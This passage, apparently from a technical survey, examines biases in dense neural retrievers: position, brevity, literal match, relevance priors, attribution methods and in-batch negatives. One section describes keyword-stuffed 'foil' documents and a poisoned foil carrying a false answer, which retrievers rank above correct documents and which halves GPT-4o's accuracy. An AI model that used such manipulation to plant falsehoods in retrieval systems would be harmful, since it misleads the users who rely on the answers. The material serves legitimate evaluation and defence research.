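In one literal-match pair, the question is "When was Seyhun born?" One document begins with "Seyhun" and the other with "Houshang Seyhoun". Both then give the same dates and description of an Iranian architect, so they answer the question equally well. The retrievers gave a higher score to the document whose name matched the question.

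The main tests covered six retrievers: Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, RetroMAE, COCO-DR and two Dragon models. The retrievers gave higher scores to short documents and to documents with early evidence, exact names or repeated names. On the answer test, the Dragon models most clearly preferred the document with the answer, whereas the original Contriever tended to score it lower than the other document. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to Contriever's training, which used pairs of excerpts from the same text instead of questions with answers.

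Some of the pairs differ in more than one property. In the answer test's example, about the sister city of the Italian town of Leonessa, the document with the answer opens with a sentence about the town's French twin, while the other opens with a general description of where Leonessa is. These sentences differ in length and subject as well as in whether they contain the answer, so Contriever may partly be favoring general descriptions.

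The repetition example has a similar problem. The question is where James Paul Maher was born, and the evidence sentence calls him only "Maher". The document with more mentions also gives his full name and says he was a congressman. The other never gives his full name, so the first is better evidence that this is the right Maher.

### Significance and size

Fayyaz and colleagues compare the t-statistics from their tests and conclude that brevity, literal match and position are the most harmful biases, and that biases often outweigh the presence of the answer. But a t-statistic depends on the number of pairs and how consistent the difference is across them, as well as on the size of the difference. Measuring the same differences on 1,000 pairs instead of 250 would double every t-statistic. Using 250 pairs in every test removes the effect of sample size from the comparison, but a bias can still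 rank higher because its effect is more consistent rather than larger.

Suppose that moving the evidence lowers a document's score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that including the answer raises it by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 250 pairs, the $t$-statistic is 31.6 for position and 15.8 for the answer, even though including the answer changes the average score five times as much.

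Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations. In the literal-match test, $t$ was 14.37 for the fine-tuned Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+, which gives average differences of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the matching name would score higher in about 82% of pairs for Contriever and 85% for Dragon+.

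Raw score differences can also mislead, because models use different scales. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each model, equal to the median score gap between neighbouring results in its top ten. A document wins a pair only if its score is higher by more than this threshold, since a smaller difference would probably not change the ranking. The test result is the share of pairs the first document wins minus the share it loses.

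By this measure, adding an irrelevant sentence to relevant passages had an effect of +0.13 for the BERT ranker, +0.27 for T5 and −0.18 for BM25. In a large sample, even a small effect can be statistically significant. Across 515,401 pairs of passages with the same relevance grade, longer passages had an advantage of only 0.05 with EPIC, another ranker, but the effect was significant even with a strict correction for running many tests.

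A result near zero can also come from strong preferences in opposite directions. When MacAvaney and colleagues replaced relevant passages with the text of the query, EPIC's result was +0.08. The model clearly favored the copied query in 1,321 pairs and the relevant passage in 1,129, with few ties. A tester should therefore report wins, losses and ties separately.

Before designing their tests, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval failures by tracing the scores to individual words. They identified a long document as a problem in 33 failures, a missing answer in 19, and position in two. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it suggests that a property can affect scores consistently and still cause few errors in a particular collection.

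### A document without the answer against one with it

The tests of position, literal match, brevity and repetition compare two documents that both contain the answer, so they can't show whether a bias would make a retriever choose a document without it. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by combining several biases in one pair of documents. The document without the answer, which they call the foil, repeats the entity's name twice and adds a sentence about it. The other document has the evidence sentence in the middle, with the same four sentences from an unrelated document before and after it.

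One question is who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The foil gives the title twice, then says the game received mixed reviews. The other document says that Ubisoft published the game, but puts this statement between two copies of the same four sentences from an article about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

The table shows how often each retriever scored the document with the answer higher. It also includes ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger dense retriever.

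| Retriever | Document with the answer preferred | t |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | −34.6 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% | −41.5 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.8% | −42.3 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | −36.5 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | −40.9 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% | −32.9 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | −21.0 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | −36.9 |

Contriever chose correctly for one of 250 questions, and ReasonIR-8B for 20. In the last two rows, ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B have almost the same accuracy but very different values of $t$, which shows the weakness of the $t$-statistic.

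These failures are severe, but the documents are unnatural. Eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer are about something else, and few real texts switch subject for one sentence and then repeat themselves. The foil is at least about the right game, so choosing it is somewhat reasonable for a retriever that matches documents by their general subject. On an ordinary collection of 105,925 documents from the same dataset, the six main retrievers had a Recall@10 between 53% and 63%.

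The foil looks more like a page filled with keywords to attract searches. The test is therefore better evidence that people could manipulate these retrievers than that the retrievers usually miss the answer. It also doesn't show which property caused the failures. To find out, a tester could start with the evidence sentence alone and add the unrelated sentences before and after it in separate steps, comparing each version with the foil.

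Fayyaz and colleagues then measured what happens when a language model has to answer from such documents. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini one document for each question. They also made a "poisoned" version of the foil by adding the evidence sentence with a false answer in place of the right one, such as Electronic Arts instead of Ubisoft. These are the shares of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o:

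| Document given to the model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Document with the answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| No document | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Poisoned foil | 32.0% | 30.8% |

The foil didn't give GPT-4o the answer, but it did little other harm. Accuracy was 62.8% with the foil and 64.8% with no document, a difference of only five questions. The poisoned foil lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points compared with no document, a loss of about half the model's correct answers. The paper's abstract reports this as a 34% drop.

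Five of the six main retrievers always scored the poisoned foil above the document with the right answer, and Contriever did so in 98.8% of cases. Part of the foil's advantage is reasonable, because it appears to answer the question and a retriever can't detect that Electronic Arts didn't publish the game. The false statement would also mislead a language model however the document was found. The experiment gave the language model only one document, whereas real systems usually supply several, some of which might contradict the false one.

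### Where position bias arises in training

Fayyaz and colleagues tested finished retrievers, so their results don't show when the biases arose. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed position bias through the training of one retriever, a version of the language model T5 that could read 2,048 tokens. Its training had three stages:

1. **Language modelling.** The model filled in missing words in web documents.
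2. **Contrastive pre-training.** It learned to match two random excerpts from the same document, with in-batch negatives.
3. **Fine-tuning.** It learned to match MS MARCO queries with relevant documents, using in-batch and hard negatives.

After the first stage, the model filled in missing words about equally well throughout a document. The researchers also divided documents into ten equal parts and compared each part's vector with the vector for the whole document. The similarity was roughly the same for all ten parts. After the second stage, it fell steadily from the first part to the last, so the bias appeared when the model began learning to represent a document as one vector.

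Coelho and colleagues took 1,130 queries for which the relevant passage in the document was known, moved that passage to ten different places, and searched again. Retrieval improved when the passage was at the start and got worse everywhere else. Further fine-tuning widened this gap, and a larger retriever, RepLLaMA-7B, showed the same pattern.

Favoring the beginning of a document can help a retriever trained on MS MARCO, because the relevant passages tend to come early. In 75,000 of the training documents, the median relevant passage started only 746 characters in. The second stage is harder to explain, because it drew its excerpts at random from anywhere in the document. Coelho and colleagues suggest the cause is that people writing for the web put the most representative paragraphs first. If so, the beginning of a document predicts the content of the other excerpts better than the end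 does.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether position bias comes from the training data. They had a language model write questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable from only the first, middle or last third of the article. Three other models checked where the answer was, and the researchers discarded questions on which the three did not clearly agree. They then fine-tuned eight language models on four training sets of about 41,000 examples each. Three of the sets each had answers in only one third of the articles, and the fourth had answers spread evenly across the thirds. In every batch, the negatives were about as long as the right document, so the models could not use length to find it.

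All eight models favored the position that their training data had favored. These are the nDCG@10 scores for one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, on a test that groups questions by where the answer appears:

| Answers in training | Early answers in the test | Late answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| Last third | 0.415 | 0.702 |

This bias is a shortcut. If the text that matches the question is always near the beginning, a retriever can ignore the rest of the document and still distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Such a retriever fails when the matching text comes later in the document.

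Yu and colleagues measured position sensitivity as the relative drop in performance from a model's best answer position to its worst. On the test in the table, ModernBERT-base dropped 43% when its training answers were all in the first third and 9% when they were spread evenly. Across the tests, spreading the answers reduced this sensitivity by 56–87% compared with the worst of the other three training sets. Compared with just the early-answer training set, which most resembles MS MARCO, the reduction on the same test was 52–86%. Average retrieval performance matched or nearly matched that of the best of the other training sets.

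However, an ordinary benchmark could persuade a developer to keep the bias. Yu and colleagues also tested their models on three datasets from BEIR:

| Dataset | Trained on early answers | Trained on evenly spread answers |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.393 |

The evidence in FEVER and HotpotQA is mostly near the beginning of the documents, so favoring early text raises the score. In SciFact, the evidence is less concentrated there. The better model for a search engine depends on where the answers are in the documents it searches, which a developer can check on a sample of queries.

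The training questions were artificial, and Yu and colleagues left out hard negatives to avoid adding another source of position bias. Balanced data might therefore help less in typical training.

Position tests also need a check on input length. The BERT model in this study reads at most 512 tokens, so if a tester moves the answer past that point, the retriever never receives it. The score would fall even if the retriever had no position bias.

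### Brevity and the limits of one vector

Preferring the shorter of two documents that contain the same evidence may be reasonable. Someone who wants to know which series an episode belongs to can find the answer faster in one sentence than in a page about the plot. BM25's correction for length also favors the shorter document. The preference does harm when a short document without the answer outranks a long one that has it, but the brevity test doesn't measure this because both of its documents contain the answer.

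A lower score for long documents may not be a learned rule at all. Contriever makes a document's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Suppose that $m$ of a document's $n$ tokens are in the evidence sentence. If the evidence tokens match the query with an average score of $s_e$ and the others with an average of $s_r$, the document scores

$$\frac{m}{n}\,s_e + \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)s_r.$$

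If an evidence sentence of 20 tokens has $s_e = 1$ and the other text has $s_r = 0.2$, the sentence scores 1 by itself and 0.28 in a document of 200 tokens. Averaging alone causes this drop, whether or not the model has learned to score short documents higher. In a real model the context also changes each token's vector, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Fayyaz and colleagues call this dilution a "pollution effect" and suspect that it also affects retrievers that use the vector of one special token instead of an average.

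A related limit is that one vector has to represent both a document's general subject and its details. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, call the conflict between these aims the "granularity dilemma".

Retraining can help distinguish a capacity limit from a learned shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. BERT could already represent word order, but the original data had rarely required it to do so. The experiment by Yu and colleagues distinguishes the two explanations for position in the same way. Fayyaz and colleagues did no retraining, so their results can't distinguish them for length. A tester could train a retriever on data in which the right document is no shorter than the negatives. If long documents still lost as much of their score, a capacity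 limit would be the more likely cause.

There is some indirect evidence for a capacity limit. In tests by MacAvaney and colleagues, length had no significant effect on the BERT ranker when two passages were equally relevant, and that ranker doesn't have to compress a passage into one vector. But the passages averaged only about 73 words, and the test was different. A capacity limit on single vectors also can't fully explain the combined test's result, because ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every token and still chose the foil more than 92% of the time.

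More balanced training data can weaken a length bias that the retriever has learned, but a bias caused by limited vector capacity requires shorter passages or more vectors. Many systems, like DPR, already split documents into passages of similar length, so a length bias can affect the ranking less.

### Newer embedding models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that some of these biases persist in newer models. *PosIR* tested ten popular embedding models on 310 datasets covering ten languages and 31 subject areas. Position bias was widespread and increased with document length. Most models favored the beginning of a document, but NV-Embed-v2 favored later text, so a tester shouldn't assume the direction of the bias.

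*Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested literal matching in mathematics and in records of AI agents' actions. Retrievers had to find an item with the same underlying structure as the query but different surface details. When the mathematical problems were heavily disguised, the right match appeared in the results but never came first. In the agent records, retrieval did worse than chance when the right matches could not share object names with the query, so shared words must have drawn the retrievers towards wrong items. This task is harder than recognising two names for one person, so the results support the finding about literal matches but do not replicate it directly.

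Neither study repeats the brevity or repetition tests. Fayyaz and colleagues published their code and dataset, so a developer can run all five tests on a new model by encoding a few thousand short texts.

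## Looking for the cue in the embeddings

Editing a document or withholding part of a query tests only cues that someone has already thought of. In the pneumonia study, the researchers noticed one scanner's inverted colors only because they looked through the images by hand, but nobody can read through millions of passages. A search for unknown cues can start from the document vectors instead. A dense retriever scores a document only through its vector, so anything about the document that affects its score must be encoded in that vector.

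### A score for documents without a query

In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) looked in these vectors for a preference that doesn't depend on the query. Annotators label only a small part of a collection. If most of the documents they label as relevant are of one kind, such as introductions to encyclopedia articles, a retriever may learn to score that kind higher whatever the user asks. Valentini and colleagues call this a relevance prior and write it as $P(R=1 \mid d)$, the probability, given only the content of document $d$, that annotators would select it as relevant. A document with a low value resembles documents that annotators rarely select, but it may still be relevant.

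They estimate the prior with a logistic regression on the document's vector $\phi(d)$:

$$\hat{P}(R=1 \mid d) = \sigma(w^{\top}\phi(d) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The retriever stays frozen, so only $w$ and $b$ change during training. The positive examples are documents labelled relevant in the retriever's training data, and the negatives are the hard negatives from the same data. The regression never receives a query. Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe. If it can separate the two groups among new documents, the vectors contain information about which kinds of document annotators select.

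To find out whether the prior affects search results, Valentini and colleagues measured each document's findability, which is its average score over the set $Q_d$ of queries for which it is relevant:

$$F(d) = \frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q \in Q_d} s(p_q), \qquad s(p_q) = \begin{cases} 1/p_q & \text{if } p_q \leq 100 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_q$ is the document's rank for query $q$. Suppose a repair guide is relevant to two queries and ranks 2nd for the first and 10th for the second. Its findability is (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 0.3. If it fell out of the top 100 for the second query, its findability would drop only to 0.25, but if it rose to 1st for the first query, its findability would reach 0.55. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often a document ranks at or near the top.

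### Planting a cue

Valentini and colleagues first checked whether their method could detect a preference they had created. They took 1,000 training queries with their relevant documents from LoTTE, a search benchmark made from Stack Exchange answers, and added about 200,000 unlabelled documents of similar topic and length. They put the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the unlabelled ones. They also tried adding it to all of the relevant documents and none of the unlabelled ones, and to half of each.

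They fine-tuned two small models, E5-small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with in-batch negatives and hard negatives from BM25. The string "[X]" was useful for telling relevant documents from the hard negatives, because most of the hard negatives lacked it. It would not have been useful if the only negatives had been other queries' relevant documents, which had it as often as the right document did. In the test data, half of the relevant documents had the string, so it no longer helped to find them.

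The biased training moved relevant and unlabelled documents into different regions of the vector space. The probe's scores on new documents followed the presence of "[X]", more closely when the training bias was stronger. Relevant documents without the string were harder to find than those with it, and this gap also grew with the bias. BM25 and the models trained on balanced data showed no such gap.

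Only the string differed between the versions, so this experiment shows that a retriever can learn a relevance prior from its training data and that the prior can hide relevant documents. It doesn't show how often this happens, because few real cues are as clean as a fixed string at the start of a document. Developers can also use the procedure to test another detection method, by planting a cue in a copy of the training data, retraining a small model and seeing whether the method finds the cue. If the method misses the planted cue, its failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that the model has none.

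### Results for three current retrievers

The main tests covered three retrievers with high benchmark scores: bge-en-icl (BGE below), NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Valentini and colleagues trained their main probe on BGE's vectors because its training data are public. The data supplied about 2.3 million relevant documents and 13 million negatives. They used AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the probe separated relevant from unlabelled documents. These are the 95% confidence intervals on documents that the probe had not trained on:

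| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.926–0.940 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.886–0.911 |
| MIRACL | 0.834–0.845 |
| Natural Questions | 0.753–0.772 |
| DBpedia | 0.636–0.655 |
| MS MARCO | 0.590–0.648 |
| FiQA | 0.536–0.603 |
| LoTTE | 0.546–0.550 |
| SciFact | 0.450–0.545 |
| NFCorpus | 0.426–0.500 |

The four highest values are all for collections of Wikipedia text. On SciFact and NFCorpus, which cover scientific claims and medicine, the probe did no better than guessing, so the prior is not a general measure of document quality.

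Documents with a high prior for one of the three retrievers tended to have a high prior for the others. Valentini and colleagues trained a separate probe for each retriever and scored 10,000 documents from two collections. The correlations between the probes' scores were 0.49–0.54 on LoTTE and 0.55–0.69 on MIRACL. The retrievers probably learned this preference from the same labels, because their training data overlap heavily.

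Valentini and colleagues then sorted the relevant documents in 11 datasets by their prior and compared findability. For all three retrievers, documents with a higher prior were generally easier to find. The trend was clear on six datasets, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and weaker on the other five. With BM25, findability rose with the prior on DBpedia and LoTTE, fell on Climate-FEVER and MIRACL, and stayed flat on MS MARCO.

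BM25 is a control because it doesn't learn from relevance labels. Where findability under BM25 also rises with the prior, part of the trend probably comes from documents that are easier for any search method to find. A probe's AUC is a poor measure of harm. On Climate-FEVER the AUC was about 0.9 but the findability trend was weak, while on LoTTE the AUC was only 0.55 and the trend was clear.

### Comparing matched documents

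Documents with a high prior might be easier to find for other reasons. They tend to be longer (the correlation between length and prior is 0.45 on Climate-FEVER), and a longer document gives a query more words to match. The number of relevant documents per query also affects the scores. If a query has ten relevant documents, their average score is only 0.29 even when a perfect retriever puts them in the top ten places.

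Valentini and colleagues therefore took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from MIRACL that were in the top 10% by prior and paired each with the most similar paragraph from the bottom 10%. They measured similarity on ten features, including length, position in the article, word rarity, and density of names and numbers. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs substantially more easily. BM25 had a considerably smaller gap, although the paper's summary suggests it had none.

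The matching does not control for at least one likely cause, how well known the subject is. One printed pair matches the National Railway Museum in York with a historic commercial building in New Providence, Iowa. The two paragraphs have almost the same length and density of names, but a language model's training data probably contains much more about the museum. Dense retrievers do worse on little-known entities, so this difference could widen the gap even without a query-independent preference.

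The artificial queries are another weakness. One query for the Iowa paragraph asks how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters. Other Wikipedia paragraphs may well answer that better, but ranking them higher would count as a failure. The museum's query, about why museums display historical transport, suits its paragraph better.

### Describing the favored documents

A probe scores each document but doesn't explain the score. To find out what the scores reflected, Valentini and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 500 pairs of documents, one from each of two groups, and asked it to describe how the groups differed. The groups had neutral names so that the model couldn't guess which was which. GPT-4.1 mini then used the description to sort 250 new documents. Its accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, shows how well the description generalises.

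They first compared documents labelled relevant with unlabelled ones, which shows what annotators select:

| Dataset | Labelled relevant | Unlabelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | Long overviews of climate science and other major topics | Short entries on minor, local topics | 89.6% |
| FEVER | Thorough summaries of well-known subjects | Short entries on obscure subjects | 80.8% |
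| MIRACL | Opening paragraphs that make sense alone | Later paragraphs with unexplained pronouns | 67.2% |
| Natural Questions | Clear introductions | Fragments without context | 64.0% |

The way researchers built the datasets explains much of this. Annotators wrote MIRACL's questions from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and FEVER's claims came from frequently visited articles.

They also compared the quarter of documents with the highest prior and the quarter with the lowest, which shows what the retriever's vectors associate with relevance:

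| Dataset | High prior | Low prior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRACL | Full, explanatory paragraphs | Isolated facts and introductions to lists | 77.6% |
| LoTTE | Explanations of theory and concepts | Practical, step-by-step guides | 73.6% |
| MS MARCO | Clean, factual prose | Badly formatted or commercial text | 69.2% |
| SCIDOCS | Health and behavior, in abstracts with headings | Technical and mathematical work, in one paragraph | 59.2% |

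With 250 documents, each accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, so the SCIDOCS description is only modestly better than guessing.

Some of these preferences are reasonable, since a badly formatted advertisement is unlikely to answer most questions. But a practical guide may be what a user needs, and a preference for theory would lower its rank.

The descriptions also combine several properties. For example, the full description of low-prior MS MARCO documents mentions garbled apostrophes, missing first letters and sales language. A tester could isolate the effect of the apostrophes by repairing only those in a few hundred documents and comparing the scores before and after.

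### What a probe can establish

A probe that separates relevant from unlabelled documents doesn't show where the information it uses came from. Retrievers start as language models, which already represent style and topic. Valentini and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on vectors from Mistral-7B, the language model from which BGE was made. BGE's vectors gave a higher AUC on eight of ten datasets, and on five of these the confidence intervals did not overlap. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a signal that was already partly present. Whether relevance labels were responsible is less certain, because BGE's fine-tuning data also included clustering and classification tasks.

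Nor does a probe show that the retriever uses the information to rank documents. A further calculation can help with this. If $\bar{q}$ is the average of many query vectors, the score of document vector $d$ for query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

$$q^{\top}d = \bar{q}^{\top}d + (q-\bar{q})^{\top}d.$$

The term $\bar{q}^{\top}d$ shifts a document's score by the same amount for every query. Suppose one coordinate represents encyclopedic style, with a value of 0.5 for an encyclopedia entry and 0 for a practical guide. If queries average 0.2 on that coordinate, it adds 0.1 to the entry's score on average. If they average 0, a probe can still detect the style, but the style gives the entry no consistent advantage. A tester could calculate $\bar{q}^{\top}d$ from a few thousand real queries and check whether it rises with the prior. The queries need to cover many subjects, because an average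 over medical queries would rightly favor medical documents.

Valentini and colleagues treat the planted string as causal evidence, but describe the results for real retrievers only as an association. They found worse results for some documents, but no fall in overall retrieval performance. An ordinary benchmark might even reward a relevance prior, since the annotators who chose its relevant documents may have shared the preferences of those who labelled the training data.

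### Dividing a score among the words

Attribution methods work on a single result and estimate how much each part of the input contributed. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, developed one for models such as BERT. Each layer of such a model mixes information between tokens, so the final vector for one token also contains information from the others. DecompX keeps track of every token's share. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, it writes

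$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell},$$

where $x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part that came from input token $k$.

1. At the input, each token's vector belongs entirely to that token.
2. When an attention layer combines the vectors of several tokens, DecompX combines their shares with the same weights.
3. A nonlinear function $f$ can't be applied to each share separately, because the results would not add up. DecompX multiplies every share by $f(x)/x$ instead, where $x$ is their sum.
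4. DecompX also divides the constants that each layer adds among the tokens.

The shares still add up to the model's own vector at the end. Fayyaz and colleagues used this to divide a retriever's score between pairs of tokens:

$$E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p) = \sum_i\sum_j q_i^{\top}p_j,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the query vector that came from query token $i$, and $p_j$ is the share of the passage vector that came from passage token $j$. A heat map of these terms shows which words in the query and passage raised the score together.

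In their examples, "Esteban Gomez" in a query failed to match "Estevao Gomes" in a document. Names near the beginning of a document contributed more than later ones, repeating a name raised the score, and the answer contributed less than the name from the question. They traced 60 failed searches and found a problem with literal matching in 11 and with repetition in six. These patterns suggested which properties to test with edited documents. But the heat maps were a poor guide to the strength of each bias, because they rarely pointed to position, which had a strong effect in the later tests.

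A division of the score can add up correctly and still be wrong. Suppose a unit in the network outputs zero for any negative input, and two tokens contribute 1 and −3. The sum is −2, so the output is 0 and step 3 multiplies both shares by zero. The heat map would then give the second token no credit at this unit, even though removing that token's contribution would raise the output from 0 to 1.

In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) use a different method to divide the similarity score of two texts among token pairs. They track how the score changes as both inputs move away from a neutral reference. In a pilot study, a few pairs could dominate a score, but accurate predictions required most of the tokens. Someone who looks only at the brightest cells of a heat map may therefore miss much of what the model uses.

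### When attribution misses a cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue the user doesn't know about. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photos with a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. They then compared heat maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

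For the tag in X-rays of hands, four attribution methods gave these results:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Affected model, image with the tag: heat map against the tag's location | 0.65–0.81 |
| Clean model, image with the tag: heat map against the tag's location | 0.46–0.61 |
| Affected against clean model, image without the tag | 0.35–0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

The heat maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it when the model did not. On images without the tag, three methods produced rather different maps for the two models, but a developer looking for an unknown cue wouldn't have a clean model to compare against. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

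Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who didn't know about the planted cue gave models that relied on it a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them less confident but didn't lead them to reject the models. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those using a concept-based method rejected the models, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so the user has to name the right concept from the start.

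A heat map also can't highlight something that is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier trained on images with a planted patch often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was absent. A standard heat map of the misclassified image could not show the patch, so the researchers had to look at the training images. Likewise, if a document ranks low because it lacks "[X]" or an encyclopedic opening, a heat map of its words can't show the cue.

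These results are for image classifiers, and there is a counterexample from a model that compares pairs, as a retriever does. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the similarity of two X-rays into contributions from pairs of image regions. Both X-rays came from patients with COVID-19, and the model, PubMedCLIP, correctly represented them as similar. The heat map showed that much of the similarity came from text printed on both images, which the researchers had not needed to suspect beforehand. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the cases without it from the more varied of its two sources.

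A person could easily see the printed text and tell that it had nothing to do with the disease. A preference for theory over practical advice, however, has no single location in a document and may look like a preference for good answers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the broad negative conclusion. It argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on that task.

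Combining many heat maps could reveal patterns that are not visible in single examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare models across a whole dataset. Another method, SpRAy, groups similar heat maps to find the different strategies a model uses. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size, as they often are when a shortcut fails on a few rare examples.

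### Searching for features and testing them

Word-level heat maps are often too detailed to show what a match is about. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a small selection of learned features, here at most 256. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature and gives the feature a name. *Xetrieval* then explains a search result by listing the features that the query and document share.

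Cai and colleagues tested these lists by removing the shared features from the document's vector and recalculating the similarity score. Similarity fell on all seven datasets, and it fell more than with features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Removing features that the document didn't share with the query raised similarity. This test is better evidence than a plausible heat map because it measures the effect of changing the vector.

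However, their method also extracts features from predicted vectors for a summary of the document, its possible uses, and questions it answers. For a passage by Marx, the feature "Surplus value and capitalist profit" appeared only in these extra vectors. The ordinary autoencoder listed "Detailed explanations of concepts", which is less informative about Marx but sounds much like a description of a high-prior document's style. Someone looking for a relevance prior should check whether such vague features are active for many unrelated queries. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that features learned from medical search vectors can remain interpretable on new collections, so a developer may not need to learn new ones for every dataset.

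*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. The method then uses statistical tests to select the cues that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model edits each selected cue out of some examples without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes.

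On MultiNLI, ten cues passed the statistical tests, but BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The cue that neither model relied on was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a cue.

The edits can change more than the intended cue. Short programs also can't recognise topic or style, the main differences Valentini and colleagues found between documents, so a version for retrievers would need a language model to recognise them and people to check a sample of its decisions.

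### Which method to use

The choice depends on how much the tester already knows:

| Starting point | What to do first | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A known cue, such as a website's standard header | Count how often it occurs in relevant documents and in negatives | Add or remove it in document pairs, and plant it in training data at several strengths |
| A suspected cue | Examine heat maps for documents that contain it | Edit it out and compare the scores |
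| No suspicion | Train a probe, then describe the documents at both extremes | Turn each description into document pairs, with BM25 as a control |

Attribution adds little for a known cue, because editing the document measures the cue's effect directly. Planting the cue in training data at several strengths shows how strong the correlation must be before the retriever learns it.

Heat maps are most useful when the suspected cue is made up of particular words. They should include documents that contain the cue, and a comparison with a model that doesn't use the cue helps identify false alarms. If the suspected problem is a general style or something that documents lack, the tester should go straight to editing.

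If the tester doesn't already suspect a particular cue, the probe is the better place to start, because it covers the whole collection and can pick up diffuse properties such as style. It can't find every shortcut, because it detects only preferences that don't depend on the query. A conversational retriever whose shortcut is to follow the earlier turns may have no such preference, so the tester also needs to read a sample of failed searches and look for patterns in the queries.

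## What in-batch negatives reward and what they leave unlearned

A contrastive loss rewards a cue only if it helps distinguish the right document from the negatives, so the choice of negatives strongly affects which cues a retriever learns. In-batch negatives are the right documents for the other queries in the batch, and they are usually easy to reject.

### When the negatives are too easy

Suppose a retriever recognises only topics. It gives a document a score of 10 if the document's topic matches the query's, and 0 otherwise. (With cosine scores and a temperature of 0.05, a gap of 10 is a cosine difference of 0.5.) In a batch of 256, each query has one right document and 255 negatives. If none of the negatives is on the query's topic, the loss for that query is

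$$L = \ln\left(1 + 255e^{-10}\right) \approx 0.012.$$

The gradient on the right document's score, leaving out its sign, is one minus the probability that the model gives to that document. Here it is about 0.011, so training barely changes this retriever, although it can't tell two documents on the same topic apart. A single negative on the same topic makes the gradient 44 times as large:

| Negatives on the query's topic | Loss | Gradient |
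|---|---|---|
| 0 of 255 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 1 of 255 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 16 of 16,383 | 2.88 | 0.94 |

If the training data cover 1,000 equally common topics, the chance that a query in a random batch of 256 meets at least one negative on its own topic is

$$1 - 0.999^{255} \approx 22.5\%.$$

These queries supply about 93% of the total gradient, though they make up only about a quarter of the batch. In a batch of 16,384, a query has 16 negatives on its own subject on average, and the chance of having none is less than one in 10 million. But a batch that size needs far more memory, and the problem returns if the retriever learns to separate 100,000 narrower subjects, because only about 15% of queries will then have a negative on the same subject.

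Dutta, Nagalapatti and Prabhu (2026), in *HOBIT*, derive the gradient on the query vector $q_i$:

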